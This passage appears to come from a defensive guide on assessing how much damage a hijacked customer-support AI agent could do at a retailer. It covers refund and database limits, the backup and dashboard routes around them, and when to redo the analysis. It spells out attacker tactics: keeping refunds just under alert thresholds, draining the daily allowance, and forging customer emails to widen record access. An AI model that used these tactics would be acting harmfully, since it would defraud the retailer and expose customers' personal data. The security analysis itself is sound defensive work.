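| Fraudulent refunds through the agent's tool | $900,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fraudulent refunds through the payment dashboard | No known limit | No known limit | None |
| Customer records read or changed through the database tool | 180,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Customer records copied from the backups | 200,000 | 200,000 | None |
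| Recipients of fraudulent email | 180,000 | 180,000, if the attacker has the addresses | The same |
| Wiki pages read in an administrator's session | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Live website changed | Yes | Yes | No |

The two limits would achieve much less by themselves, because an attacker could get around them through the backups and the dashboard.

The refund estimate no longer depends on the retailer stopping the agent within 30 minutes. Ten refunds of $500 use up the allowance in ten seconds, and the payment company refuses the rest. The rolling 24-hour window matters because, if the limit reset at midnight, an attacker could take $5,000 just before midnight and $5,000 just after, for a total of $10,000. The retailer can tolerate only $9,000 per attack.

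With the dashboard route closed, a hijacked agent can refund at most $5,000 a day. That is below the tolerance even if every attempt succeeds, so the retailer doesn't need to run the 300 hijack attempts for this tool. Testers check the limit instead, using the same methods as for the $500 cap. The payment company's test mode may not apply the live limit, so a tester could briefly lower the live limit to $10 and try to refund $11 on a test order.

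Staff still need to notice a hijack, because a week of fraudulent refunds would cost $35,000. An alert when the total reaches $5,000 would help, although an attacker could stop at $4,900. The attacker could also use up the allowance every day, so genuine customers would have to wait for their refunds.

The database limit needs comprehensive testing. With it, the agent can still reach 400 customers' records at a time, which is below the threshold of 1,000 people in the retailer's testing plan, but a single leaked address could endanger someone. An attacker could read all 400 records in four calls, long before anyone reacted, and then read more as new tickets opened. If 200 tickets open and 200 close each day, a hijack that went unnoticed for 30 days could expose about 6,400 customers (400 + 200 × 30). If any email from a customer's address opens a ticket, an attacker could also add thousands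 of customers by forging emails from their addresses. Testers should try this, and the retailer could prevent it by making customers sign in before a ticket gives the agent access to their record.

The support mailbox now needs the most work. It contains years of correspondence, and no limit stops a hijacked agent from sending false messages, so it is still useful for testers to try hijacking the agent here. They also need to examine web fetch, which can send out anything the agent reads, and the wiki, for as long as administrators use the agent from their main accounts.

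### When to repeat the analysis

A change to the agent or its surroundings can make the map wrong. Six kinds of change call for a new analysis:

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A server that the agent already uses adds a function for deleting records | The inventory, the harm estimate and combinations with other tools |
| New scope | The mailbox token gains permission to change settings | What the token permits, and any new route to other systems |
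| New user group | The retailer lets its suppliers use the agent | Whose authority each tool uses, and who could hijack the agent |
| New data source | A team copies its old project notes into the wiki | The harm from reading them, and any passwords they contain |
| New owner | Ben moves to another department | Whether his credentials still work and who is now responsible |
| New platform default | A cloud provider changes the account that new agents use | Which account each agent has and what it can open |

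The analyst can usually start from the change and follow its effects through the map. If a server adds a tool, for instance, the analyst doesn't need to recheck the wiki's page counts. Replacing the model leaves the blast radius unchanged if the tools, credentials and limits stay the same, but testers should repeat the hijack attempts on the mailbox because the new model may be easier to hijack.

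Many of these changes happen without anyone editing the agent, so its developers may not know about them. A program can save the tool lists, scopes and permissions each night and report any differences. It won't detect a password that someone has pasted into a wiki page, which is one reason to also repeat the whole analysis at fixed intervals.

It also won't detect when existing data takes on a new meaning. Millstone and colleagues recommend a review whenever that happens. Suppose the retailer's delivery team starts opening a ticket for every order in transit. The database rule would still limit access to "customers with open tickets", but that group might now include 20,000 people instead of 400.
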